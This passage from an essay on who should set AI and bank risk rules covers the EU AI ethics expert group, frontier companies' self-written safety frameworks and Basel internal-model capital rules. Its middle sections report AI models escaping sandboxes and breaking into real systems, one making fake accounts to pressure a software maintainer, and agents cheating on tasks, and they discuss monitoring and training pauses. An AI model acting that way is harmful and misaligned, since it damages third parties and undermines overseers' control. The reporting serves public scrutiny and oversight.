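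Experts in values also disagree with one another. Metzinger wanted the guidelines to include long-term risks, while Dignum and Floridi wanted them left out. A participant in *Method, Mind, and Morality* described an AI ethics committee at a large international organisation that ended in stalemate because nobody would propose a standard. Ethicists can show what is at stake in a choice, but their training gives them no more right than engineers have to make that choice for everyone else.

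Affected people's claim to a say doesn't rest on expertise. Calling them "experts by experience" justifies including them under the capacity principle, which invites the response that others know more. The better argument for including them is that they will live with the results. In the EU process, anyone could join the European AI Alliance, an online platform, and comment on the draft guidelines. The Commission asked the expert group to reflect that input faithfully, but commenting gave people far less power than deciding would have. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* similarly concludes that companies need ways to bring outside concerns into decisions where those concerns can make a difference.

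So widening expertise improves the advice and weakens one industry's hold on it. It does not resolve the democratic worry, because the group would still consist only of experts. Resolving that would take something closer to Mill's arrangement, in which specialists advise and somebody who answers to the public decides. The Lund argument reaches much the same conclusion, that experts should be as informative as they can, explain how the technology works and point out its side effects, so that others can debate it properly.

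### How the EU's experts fare on the four questions

Commission officials judged applicants' capability from CVs, cover letters and a form documenting their competence. For organisations, they looked at the competence and seniority of the people who would attend. They examined incentives only for individuals who applied in a personal capacity and so claimed to be independent. These applicants had to declare their interests and pass a conflict-of-interest check. Company representatives did not, presumably because everyone knew whom they represented.

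Members of the group were to attend four to seven meetings a year, without pay, and to draft and comment on texts. The Commission appointed the chair on the group's recommendation and stated in advance that nothing the group produced would bind it. It seems to have used that freedom when it wrote the White Paper. In Tagesspiegel Background's *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*, two ethicists from the group complained that the Commission had failed to listen to its own experts.

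The guidelines were well written by the standards of the time. In a comment in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *"Ethics washing" made in Europe*, Metzinger called them a compromise he was not proud of, but also the best in the world. They were unusually specific, for instance in calling for an assessment of effects on fundamental rights before anyone develops a system. Stamboliev and Christiaens, in *How empty is Trustworthy AI?*, describe their aim as common ground among industry, ethicists and regulators, which helps explain why they were widely accepted and why they lacked red lines. They did little directly to prevent harm, because nobody had to follow them. Metzinger suspected that companies welcomed a long debate about ethics because it delayed binding law. The group had suspended its own discussion of legislation in November 2018 because it feared it would not finish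 the guidelines in time.

Industry gained a say over the wording and, probably, some time. Consumer and civil rights groups had seats but lost the argument over red lines. The main check on the group was that it could only advise. When officials drafted a law, their 2021 proposal treated social scoring by governments as an unacceptable risk, which restored one of the four uses that Metzinger and Bergmann had wanted to rule out. Parliament and the member states could still amend the proposal. Members of the group who lost a vote had the right to attach their reasons to the text, but that right is worth less in a body that avoids votes.

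The Commission has since required all 60 members of its scientific panel on general-purpose AI to be independent of any AI provider. But in *Calling experts! European Expert Forum on Frontier AI*, it invited mainly developers, investors and industrial companies to a forum on how Europe can compete in the most advanced AI.

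## AI companies that write and apply their own safety rules

The companies that build the most advanced AI have a much larger role than the EU's expert group, which could only advise. They decide which risks count, how to test for them and whether a model has passed. They took on this role publicly in May 2024 at an AI summit held by the UK and South Korea in Seoul, where sixteen organisations, nearly all of them companies, agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The signatories included Anthropic (which makes the Claude models), OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Google, Meta, Microsoft, the French company Mistral and the Chinese company Zhipu.

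Under the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (AGORA, 2024), each company that signed promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France. The framework would set thresholds for the levels of risk the company would consider intolerable unless it could reduce them. The company would test how close its models were to those thresholds and explain what it would do on reaching one. If it could not bring the risk below the thresholds, it would not develop or release the model at all. Governments and other "trusted actors" would have some input into the thresholds. A company could change its approach if it publicly explained why.

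Unlike the countries in Miller's climate proposal, the companies choose both the goal and the means. The commitments are also voluntary, and some signatories have not kept them. Zhipu, now called Z.ai, had still not published a framework in June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a scorecard from an advocacy group that wants stricter control of AI.

### Who decides inside a company

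Anthropic published the first framework of this kind in September 2023, and 11 other companies have followed, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the Centre for the Governance of AI. Anthropic spells out who does what in the version in force since July 2026, its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, propose changes to the policy, including its thresholds. The board of directors approves the changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees who help govern the company. Anthropic can therefore set its own thresholds without the agreement of anyone outside the company.

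One threshold concerns AI that automates AI research. Such a system could speed up progress so much that the other dangers would arrive before anyone had prepared for them. Anthropic considers the threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed, so that one year brings as much progress as two ordinary years, and automation plausibly explains much of the increase. If developers ordinarily use three times as much computing power each year and get three times as much out of each unit, effective scale grows by a factor of 3 × 3 = 9 a year. At double speed, it would grow by a factor of 9 × 9 = 81.

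In July 2026 Anthropic clarified a case that its earlier wording had left open. If growth would have slowed to a factor of 3 a year without AI's help, but AI tools keep it at 9, progress is twice as fast as it would be without AI. Anthropic would not consider the threshold crossed, because the overall pace has not risen. It argues that in such a case there may be good reason to expect the trend to continue rather than accelerate. This reading is defensible, but Anthropic chose it and would also have borne the burden of the stricter one.

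Other companies set different thresholds. The essay *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* criticizes OpenAI's highest threshold for the same danger because it requires progress to accelerate fivefold for several months, by which time about three years' worth of progress would have accumulated.

Testing is mostly internal too. Anthropic's own experts assess the risks and draft a Risk Report every three to six months. Colleagues criticise the draft, and trusted outsiders usually comment on it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then make "the ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and what the company may do next. The board and the Trust learn of the decision afterwards, and have to approve the report only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that rivals are creating similar risks anyway.

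At OpenAI, similarly, a Safety Advisory Group of internal safety leaders reviews the safeguards and makes recommendations, and the company's leadership decides (*Our updated Preparedness Framework*, 2025). The Future of Life Institute's reviewers want OpenAI to remove the leadership's power to override that group. They also could not tell which body inside Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, could stop a release against its executives' wishes.

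### Rules that change

Companies revised these frameworks often in 2025 and 2026. Before April 2025, OpenAI had promised not to release any model that posed more than a "medium risk", as Fortune (2025) reported. Its updated framework allows it to release more dangerous models if the safeguards are good enough. It also lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI must confirm that the situation has changed, announce the adjustment, judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's.

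Google DeepMind now starts to assess and reduce some risks before they reach a critical level, and has raised its security standard for models that people could misuse, according to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the company's updated safety rules.

| Date | Company | Change |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | OpenAI | Allowed itself to adjust requirements in response to a rival's release |
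| May 2025 | Anthropic | Stopped requiring its current security standard to stop sophisticated insiders |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | Dropped its pledge to pause, and added Risk Reports and a public list of safety goals |
| April 2026 | Google DeepMind | Added earlier warning levels and a higher security standard for misuse |
| April 2026 | Anthropic | Let the Trust demand outside reviews and approve the reviewers |
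| July 2026 | Anthropic | Guaranteed the full Risk Report to at least 200 employees instead of all regular-clearance staff |

Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its safety policy was the most disputed. The company had promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable, which implied that it would pause if it fell behind on safety. The new version contains no such promise. Williams and Freund point out that the old policy already let Anthropic lower its safeguards if competitors did not match them. Anthropic has therefore moved from a high standard that it could lower to a lower one that it raises if others do the same or if it has a clear lead.

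Anthropic's argument for the change has merit. Under the old rules, declaring that a model had crossed a threshold brought expensive duties or even a pause, so the company had a reason not to declare it. That could also make the company search less carefully for evidence that a model had crossed one. Removing the penalty should make Anthropic's reports more candid, but a candid report will also have much less effect on what the company has to do.

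On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the old threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective. Crossing the threshold would have required Anthropic to make a detailed case that it had dealt with the risk. Two weeks later, Anthropic's rewritten policy removed both the threshold and this requirement. But Anthropic had already published a report on the risk that Opus 4.6 might sabotage its work, which the old policy did not yet require.

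Companies have also changed their rules for reasons other than a rival's conduct. The Future of Life Institute notes that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all once banned military uses of their models, but gradually reversed these bans between 2024 and 2026 and sought defence partnerships.

### Why companies have the job

Companies hold the models, the staff and the test results. This matters most when something goes wrong, because a regulator would have to learn of the problem before it could order anything. On 20 September 2026 a model in training at OpenAI exploited a misconfigured network service and reached the live internet. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI's monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes and a person started reviewing the alert three minutes later. IT之家's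 Chinese-language report *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* adds that OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, and has built a control that can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds.

Companies can also rewrite their rules quickly. The European Commission took three years to go from calling for experts to proposing a law, while Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026. Anthropic once had its board approve tests in advance, but stopped in 2024 because its most accurate tests changed too often. A legislature is unlikely to keep up with tests that change too quickly for a company's own board.

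This is a good argument for letting companies design and run tests, but a weaker one for letting them decide how much risk the public should bear. It also assumes that companies use what they know.

### How well the companies have done

The most detailed study of the frameworks is *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), from the research organisation SaferAI. It scored 12 companies against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and gave a quotation and a reason for each score. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. The scores are low partly because the criteria come from industries with decades of practice.

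Stelling and colleagues then calculated that a company matching the best of the 12 on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. The gap was widest in risk governance, where such a company would score 75% against a median of 20%, and narrowest in risk analysis, at 39% against 17%. Governance covers matters such as who can veto a release and who audits the decision. Companies could copy these arrangements from banks or airlines without any scientific breakthrough, so a lack of technical knowledge does not explain their low governance scores. Seven of the 12 scored zero on involving internal auditors. Many used phrases such as "may consider" when discussing a pause in development, which left them free not to pause.

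This study covers what companies wrote, and it gives more credit for having a commitment than for its quality. The *AI Safety Index* covers more of what they did. Seven reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public evidence and a survey of the companies. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) lists the top scores, on a scale where an A is worth 4: Anthropic 2.66, OpenAI 2.28 and Google DeepMind 2.01. Three companies failed, and no company got more than a C- for its plans to prevent existential catastrophe. The reviewers chose their own weights and the index's publisher keeps their individual grades confidential, so nobody outside can reconstruct a score. The ranking is useful mainly for showing that the panel found even the best companies wanting.

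Companies rarely publish checks on whether they kept to their own rules. Anthropic published one after the first year of its policy and reported four shortfalls. It had finished one round of tests three days late, changed some test tasks without updating the policy, and not designed one set of tests to establish the safety margin it had promised. The most serious shortfall was that some tests lacked basic techniques for getting a model's best performance, such as letting it reason before answering or taking the best of several attempts. Tests without these techniques can miss a model's dangerous abilities.

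Anthropic judged that the risk was minimal in every case. It then extended the testing interval from three months to six and replaced the margin with a looser requirement. Both changes may have been right, since rushing makes tests worse. But Anthropic was assessing the effects of its own violations and rewriting the rules it had broken. It has since promised a roughly annual third-party review of whether it followed its procedures, but not of whether its judgments were sound.

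#### Models that got out

In July 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), Anthropic then disclosed that its models had also breached real systems during evaluations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases. Testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. The models discounted evidence that the targets were real and carried on. CNN and The Indian Express reported that Meta and Google had confirmed similar break-ins.

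These were failures by the actors widely considered most capable, in the activity that is supposed to show whether models are safe. OpenAI could probably have caught its own case. Business Today reports that when OpenAI replayed the recorded activity through its new monitoring system, the system raised an alarm at a point about 30 minutes after the escape and more than 30 hours before the break-in at Hugging Face. The test somewhat overstates the system's ability, because its designers already knew what had happened, but 30 hours would still have left a lot of time to respond.

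OpenAI acknowledges in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its monitoring in July did not cover every run in which models used tools. It had concentrated on the runs it thought riskiest. The company estimates that full monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. That leaves less computing power for research, which gives a company an incentive to monitor less than it could.

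OpenAI responded firmly after July. It paused one kind of training for two weeks on models it intended to release, kept its largest planned run on hold, and left many research workloads switched off until they met a tougher security standard. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* records that the company later designated Astra, a forthcoming model, as the first to reach the "Critical" cybersecurity level in its framework. The new controls did not stop the model from reaching the internet in September, but the quick alert suggests that they helped, because people knew it had happened while the run was still going.

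#### What outsiders can see

Outside testers could correct for a company's incentives if they had enough access. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has had a good deal of it. In a July 2026 test, it gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 internet access and switched off its cybersecurity safeguards. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and made fake accounts to pressure the person who maintained it. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that when the institute replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person, the rate of attacks did not fall. Few outsiders can run such an experiment, and most companies would be reluctant to publish the results. But the institute had let the model reach a real project, so outside testing is not automatically safer.

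Outside evaluators usually get narrower access. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* notes that, for GPT-5.5, self-improvement was the only one of OpenAI's tracked dangers that no outside evaluator tested. Anthropic has to commission a full outside review of a Risk Report only if the report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and the public version omits too much for readers to judge it. Otherwise, a review happens only if the Trust requests one or the company chooses to have one.

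The terms for the reviewers are fairly good. They cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal ties to its staff, they see the report with almost nothing redacted, and they may publish criticism within 30 days if they leave out confidential details. However, Anthropic chooses the reviewers, with the Trust's approval, and they cannot block Anthropic's decisions.

Outsiders can also test models once companies have released them. *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (2026), which the security startup Gray Swan launched in December, compares how often AI agents cheat on tasks in 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1% and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. xAI's Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9%, and another Google model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, in 62.8%.

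Cheating on a task is much less serious than causing a catastrophe, and 25 scenarios cannot cover everything an agent might do. But the results do not closely match the scorecards. Anthropic came first on both, yet its model cheated about five times as often as OpenAI's. One of Google's two models cheated nearly eight times as often as the other. A buyer or regulator would learn more about a particular model's behavior from this kind of test than from its maker's framework.

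### From safety rules to political influence

Companies that write the first rules for a new danger also influence later rules. Williams and Freund say that the companies' frameworks served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the EU, which a later section discusses. Legislators had few other examples to copy. The vocabulary of thresholds, evaluations and mitigations came largely from the companies and the researchers who worked with them, and it makes it easier to ask whether a model is past a threshold than whether anyone should be building it.

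Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator comes to serve the interests of those it regulates. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 experts on AI policy about how it might happen. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, meaning influence over which problems officials take up, and 13 mentioned advocacy. The experts worried mainly about weak regulation, no regulation, or regulation that favours some goals too much. Their answers are informed opinions about how companies gain influence, not measurements of how much they have had. Legislators can borrow from a company's framework without being captured, but it becomes capture when they stop asking for anything the companies had not already offered.

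A late 2026 proposal from OpenAI illustrates how technical knowledge can become political influence. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, called for industry-wide limits on how far AI should exceed human abilities, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*. Companies would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Altman and Brockman suggested measuring capability with perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests.

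InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report that draws on TechCrunch, describes the drawbacks of OpenAI's proposal. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that different laboratories' perplexity scores are hard to compare and do not capture the gains that models make by reasoning step by step. OpenAI calculated its published scores with internal code, so outsiders cannot verify them. If governments adopted the measure, they would be regulating OpenAI with a measure it had chosen. Altman and Brockman say that society should decide how far superintelligence may go, but they do not explain how anyone would enforce the limits or what governments would do. Hours before OpenAI's proposal, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had published legislative proposals on the pace of AI development.

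The *AI Safety Index* reviewers are sceptical of such statements. In their judgment, the public messages of leaders at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI diverged from their companies' commercial conduct and positions on legislation. It therefore seems sensible to compare a company's proposals with the bills it supports or opposes.

#### Who controls the company

When a company decides how safe its models must be, it matters who controls the company. According to Fortune's report on Anthropic's October 2026 filing to sell shares to the public, the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the board, and its trustees may not directly hold the company's stock. On almost everything else, a single share carries 50.1% of the vote. The seven co-founders hold that share through a company of their own, so public shareholders will have almost no control. The co-founders' control ends only after 90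 days with fewer than three of them remaining in that company.

The structure protects safety decisions from investors who want faster releases. The board approves changes to the safety policy, so the trustees, who choose most of the board, have at least indirect power over it. The founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which weakens their financial motive but not their control, because they keep their voting rights. The Trust's power has no end date, although it can be amended.

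The arrangement will reassure people who trust the founders and trustees, but it leaves decisions that affect everybody to perhaps a dozen people whom the public does not elect. Ordinary shareholders would not necessarily be a better check, since most of them would want profits. The arrangement therefore guards against pressure for profit, but it gives no say to the people who would suffer if the company made the wrong decision.

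### Should careful companies stay in front?

Anthropic argues that if a careful company paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research and benefit the public. Anthropic concludes that a careful company has to keep building frontier models, even though they carry risks.

Anthropic's argument extends the capacity principle by giving whoever is already responsible for safety a reason to remain the most capable. At the frontier, that means raising more money and building more powerful systems, so responsibility becomes a reason to acquire capability and the influence that comes with it.

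One criticism of the argument is that nearly every developer can use it, since nearly every developer can point to a more reckless rival. Williams and Freund fear that other companies will cite Anthropic's rewrite to weaken their own commitments without adding the new reports that came with it. They also think a company that believes in the competition problem should push much harder for regulation than Anthropic has. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist on the *AI Safety Index* panel, objects that companies once promised to release models only with adequate safety measures and now plan to release them even if they are demonstrably unsafe.

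Anthropic replies partly through its policy, which commits it to delay if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, until it can make a strong case for safety. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make a strong case for safety, it will match them. Companies are most likely to face a situation between these two, a close race in which nobody is sure what the others are doing. In that situation, Anthropic says only that it would strongly consider pausing.

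Williams and Freund began with a negative view of the change and ended with a more positive one. Anthropic could have kept its pledge and paused, kept it and used the escape clause, or dropped it and explained why. They prefer the third, because a pledge that a company will not honour misleads people about the danger. This is a persuasive defence of Anthropic's honesty, but it does not show that going ahead is safe, and they do not say it does.

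Since then, OpenAI and Anthropic have paused or delayed training, which gives some evidence of how far a pause sets a company back. OpenAI stopped some training for two weeks in the summer of 2026 and its most advanced training for 11 days in September. It also held back GPT-6.1 Astra, as its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes. Anthropic delayed the initial training of new models by six weeks, according to InfoCom. OpenAI says that its September pause hurt it competitively, yet its next release, GPT-6.2 Astra, was among the strongest models available in December. So a careful company can lose some weeks and stay competitive. No company has tried pausing for a year, and the argument for staying in front is much stronger for a pause that long.

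The conditional promises also have a practical weakness. Suppose two companies each promise to slow down once they have strong evidence that the other is being careful. If neither gets that evidence, both can race ahead without breaking their promises. For both to slow down, someone has to supply evidence that both believe. Companies are unlikely to accept each other's reports, so they need outsiders with access to all the companies.

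The argument for staying at the frontier does not require a company to judge its own safety. Anthropic writes that third-party governance would probably be the best way to carry out its recommendations for the industry, but says that no well-established organisations currently do such reviews. Williams and Freund reply that committing to work with such organisations would help create them.

### How company frameworks fare on the four questions

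The companies that signed the Seoul commitments took on responsibility by agreeing to sign, and nobody assessed their capability first. They included OpenAI, Samsung Electronics and the South Korean search company Naver. The commitments apply to models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, so the implicit test was whether a company could build such a model, and companies did not have to show that they could contain one.

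The companies had to assess risks, set thresholds, publish a framework and report on how they applied it. These duties gave them authority over nearly everything that mattered, including where to set the thresholds, how to interpret the tests, whether to release a model and how to word the rules. The duty to publish has been the most useful to outsiders, because the published texts allowed Stelling and colleagues to score the frameworks and Williams and Freund to show what Anthropic removed.

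AI companies have prevented some harm that no one else could have prevented, and the best of them now react within minutes when a model escapes. But companies have also let their models break into other people's systems, and four leading developers, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, weakened or dropped their pledges to pause when keeping them might soon have put them at a disadvantage.

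Executives, founders and a few trustees gained most of the influence. Their employees are among the more promising checks on them. Anthropic now has to show each full Risk Report to at least 200 staff, who can report breaches anonymously, and it has promised not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop them raising safety concerns publicly. How well this check works depends on the employer. The *AI Safety Index* reviewers thought Meta's whistleblowing policy was reasonable on paper but that the company had undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement.

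## Banks that calculate their own risk: a measured precedent

Since 2007, large banks have estimated their own risk for regulators. This resembles an AI company's safety framework, in which the firm also measures a danger and the result determines what it has to do. But researchers could later check the banks' estimates by looking at which loans defaulted.

A bank lends mostly other people's money and some of its shareholders' money, which regulators call capital. When borrowers fail to repay, the capital absorbs the loss first. If losses exceed the capital, the bank fails, and depositors, other banks or the state bear the rest. Because governments insure deposits and sometimes rescue banks, a bank's owners bear only part of the cost of a failure and tend to want less capital than would be good for everyone else. Regulators therefore set a minimum.

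The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central banks and supervisors, sets the international minimum for bank capital. Its first accord, Basel I (1988), required capital equal to 8% of a bank's risk-weighted assets, which are its loans and other assets, each multiplied by a weight that reflects its risk. Loans to companies had a weight of 100%, so a bank needed €8 of capital for every €100 it lent to a company, whether that company was secure or struggling. Banks could therefore earn more interest by lending to riskier companies without holding more capital.

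Basel II, which took effect in 2007, let banks choose between two ways of setting risk weights. The standard approach kept the weights mostly fixed. In the internal ratings-based approach, a bank used its own models to estimate the probability that each borrower would default within a year, and a formula turned the estimate into a weight. An advanced version also let banks estimate how much they would lose in a default.

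Regulators let banks calculate their own risk because of the banks' capability. *Do Not Blame Basel* (Arnal and Lannoo, 2026) explains that a sophisticated bank may be able to measure risk more precisely than a simple rule can, and that a bank allowed to use its own models has a reason to build good ones.

### What a lower estimate is worth

Suppose a bank lends €10 million, unsecured, to a manufacturer. The loan is invented, but the weights come from the Basel II formula.

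| How the bank sets the weight | Weight | Capital required |
|---|---|---|
| Standard approach | 100% | €800,000 |
| Own model, 0.54% chance of default | 76% | €608,000 |
| Own model, 0.38% chance of default | 65% | €520,000 |

Each capital figure is the loan times the weight times 8%. Lowering the estimate from 0.54% to 0.38% frees €88,000 of capital, enough to support another €1.7 million of similar lending. Finding out which estimate is right takes thousands of loans, not just this one, because the manufacturer has a more than 99% chance of surviving the year in either case.

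### What happened to the German loans

*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) uses a register of all large loans kept by Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank. From 2008, banks had to report their estimated probability of default for each loan. Of the 1,603 banks in the data, 45 applied to use their own risk models. These banks were on average a hundred times as large as the others and made about half the loans.

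Supervisors had to approve a bank's risk models before the bank could use them to set its capital. The bank had to show that it had already used a model internally for at least three years, and it moved to the new approach one portfolio at a time. Supervisors held back models with too little data or poor results, and they did not have the staff to examine everything at once. So for several years, a bank's own estimates determined the capital for some of its loans, while fixed weights still applied to others for which it made the same kind of estimate. Behn and colleagues compared the two groups from 2008 to 2012, using one observation per loan per year.

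| | Estimate determined the capital | Fixed weight still applied |
|---|---|---|
| Loans, counted yearly | 237,985 | 59,000 |
| Average estimated chance of default | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| Share that defaulted within a year | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Average interest rate | 8.8% | 7.9% |

Banks underestimated defaults by about a third where a low estimate reduced the capital they had to hold, but slightly overestimated them where the estimate had no effect on capital. The gap appeared in all five years, during both the downturn and the recovery, so the financial crisis alone does not explain it.

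The two groups might have contained different kinds of borrowers. Behn and colleagues therefore looked at firms that borrowed from two of these banks in the same year, where one bank's estimate determined how much capital it had to hold and the other's did not. A firm's chance of default does not depend on which bank estimates it, so the estimates should have been about the same, but those that determined capital were 22% to 29% lower. For a typical borrower, this cut the required capital by 12.5% to 17.5%.

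Banks underestimated default risk most where doing so saved them the most capital. Under the Basel formula, required capital rises fastest with estimated risk for the safest borrowers, so lowering their estimated risk slightly saves a lot. In the quarter of loans that banks rated safest, the average estimated default rate was 0.06% and the actual rate was 0.53%. For every €100 of unsecured lending in that group, banks held €1.90 of capital and would have needed €6.10 if they had used the actual rate. Banks with little spare capital also gave lower estimates than better-capitalised banks for the same firm. Across all the model-based loans, Behn and colleagues estimate the missing capital at €34.7 billion, or 76% more than the rules required for the unsecured part.

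It is harder to say whether the banks knew they were underestimating risk. They charged higher interest on the loans whose risk they underestimated, even to the same firm in the same year, which suggests that they knew. But the register does not record interest rates, so Behn and colleagues inferred them from repayment schedules and company accounts, for only about 12,000 observations. The researchers do not accuse the banks of fraud. Banks did not lower their estimates for existing loans when a portfolio changed approach, a step that supervisors would probably have noticed. The underestimation was worst in loans that banks made after the reform.

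One innocent explanation is that the bank whose model gives a firm the lowest risk estimate will offer it the best terms and win its business. The bank then unintentionally fills its loan book with firms whose risk its model underestimates. Behn and colleagues cannot rule this out, although the interest rates suggest it is not the full explanation. Either way, the banks had less capital to absorb losses than regulators intended.

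The models that supervisors had approved were better than the unapproved ones at distinguishing borrowers who would default from those who would not. So the supervisors had chosen well, and the banks had the skill that justified the policy. The banks used that skill to rank borrowers correctly, but still underestimated the overall level of risk. The incentive to underestimate it is the kind that, in the example of the strongest swimmer, makes the rescue worse and so lowers capability.

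The reform also affected competition. Banks that adopted their own models increased lending by about 9% relative to banks that did not, although the two groups' lending had grown at similar rates before. Behn and colleagues describe this as a subsidy to size, in a system where the failure of a very large bank is already the biggest danger. They do not judge whether the reform was bad overall, since the extra lending may have helped borrowers and banks' capital may have matched the risk of individual loans more closely than before.

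### Who shaped the rules

In *From failure to failure* (2012), the political scientist Ranjit Lall used the Basel Committee's documents, press releases and interviews to trace how banks got this discretion. He reports that the Committee set out in 1998 to replace Basel I without lowering the overall level of capital or favouring some banks over others. The Institute of International Finance, a lobby for large American and European banks, had been pressing for the use of internal models since November 1997.

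Regulators were sceptical at first. Economists at the Bank of England saw "significant hurdles", and two at the US Federal Reserve found that large American banks' rating systems were less advanced than people had assumed. The Committee gave the idea a few paragraphs in its first consultation paper, in 1999. By mid-2000 every member supported it, and the Committee set it out in detail in the second draft, in 2001.

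The Institute had unusual access. Its founders included Peter Cooke, who chaired the Committee until 1988, and its managing director was a close friend of William McDonough, who chaired the Committee from 1998 to 2003. Small banks and developing countries mostly learned of the approach from the second draft. An officer of an American community bank association recalled arriving when the approach was "already set in stone". When five large developing countries complained in 2002, McDonough accused them of trying to "derail the whole process". Their fears were reasonable. In 2006 the Committee's own study projected that banks using the advanced approach would need up to 26.7% less capital, while those on the standard approach would need 1.7% more.

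Lall argues that timing decided the outcome. Whoever arrives first shapes a text that becomes harder to change as people invest in it, and later arrivals can't appeal to legislators, because legislators don't follow the technical detail. He rejects the rival theory that the United States got what it wanted, noting that Congress criticised American regulators for putting the country's regional banks at a disadvantage.

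The sequence of events fits Lall's account, but it doesn't prove that the Committee would have refused internal models without the lobbying. Basel I had faults, and letting banks measure risk more finely was an obvious remedy. But the Committee also had reason to doubt banks' models, which it had accepted for trading losses in 1995. In early 1999, while the Committee was drafting Basel II, Bankers Trust reported that its losses had exceeded its model's limit on five days in one quarter, though the model implied this should happen on one day in a hundred. By Lall's account, nobody on the Committee questioned the continued use of such models.

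The German results are also consistent with the supervisors having been merely naive. Behn and colleagues point out that supervisors assessed models one at a time, with few defaults in each, and never saw the interest rates.

### A floor under the models

After the 2008 financial crisis, the Basel Committee tested how much banks' risk models disagreed. For a 2013 study, 32 large banks assessed the same hypothetical loans. Arnal and Lannoo report that if every bank had started with a capital ratio of 10%, the differences would have moved the ratio by up to two percentage points in either direction, so two banks with the same loans and capital could have reported 8% and 12%.

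In 2017 the Committee agreed on an output floor as part of Basel III. A bank may still use its models, but its total risk-weighted assets cannot fall below 72.5% of what the standard approach would give. In the Committee's example, a bank's models give risk-weighted assets of 76 and the standard approach gives 140, so the bank must use 0.725 × 140 = 101.5. At a requirement of 8%, it needs 8.12 of capital, compared with 6.08 under its models alone and 11.2 under the standard approach. The Committee also withdrew the advanced approach for loans to banks and to companies with revenue above €500 million.

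The floor helps because nobody has to prove that a model is wrong. But it also penalises a bank whose loans really are as safe as its model estimates, and the French supervisor wants permanent changes to it. Alexander (2026) reports in *Senior French bank regulator calls for output floor reforms* that the deputy head of the French authority said model reviews had already dealt with the variation between banks. The largest such review, by the European Central Bank between 2016 and 2021, produced over 5,000 findings and added about €275 billion to banks' risk-weighted assets. Arnal and Lannoo reply that large differences persisted even after that review, which seems a good reason to keep both the reviews and the floor.

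Banks are lobbying again over the floor. In the EU it stands at 55% in 2026 and should reach 72.5% in 2030, with temporary relief for some mortgages and company loans until 2032. The European Banking Federation wants to prolong the relief and, to a lesser extent, lower the 72.5%. Finnish and Dutch supervisors are resisting the French regulator's push for permanent changes, Wilkes reports in *French regulator wants permanent changes to EU's output floor* (2026). In July, the European Commission said in its *Questions and answers on the Report on the competitiveness of the banking sector* that it would assess the floor's impact and examine the relief. Britain will apply its version from January 2027, according to Eurofi's *Divergent global implementation of Basel 3* (2026).

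In the United States, a March 2026 proposal would instead abolish internal models for credit risk at the largest banks, so a floor on the models' results would have little effect. Even without these models, those banks' capital requirements would fall by about 5%, whereas a 2023 draft would have raised them by up to 20%. *Lazít a Fed* (Portfolio, 2026), a Hungarian report, attributes the change to heavy lobbying. *Fed set to finalize 'Basel' bank capital rules by end of year* (Schroeder, 2026) reports that the Federal Reserve's head of supervision expects a final vote in December.

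### What carries over to AI companies

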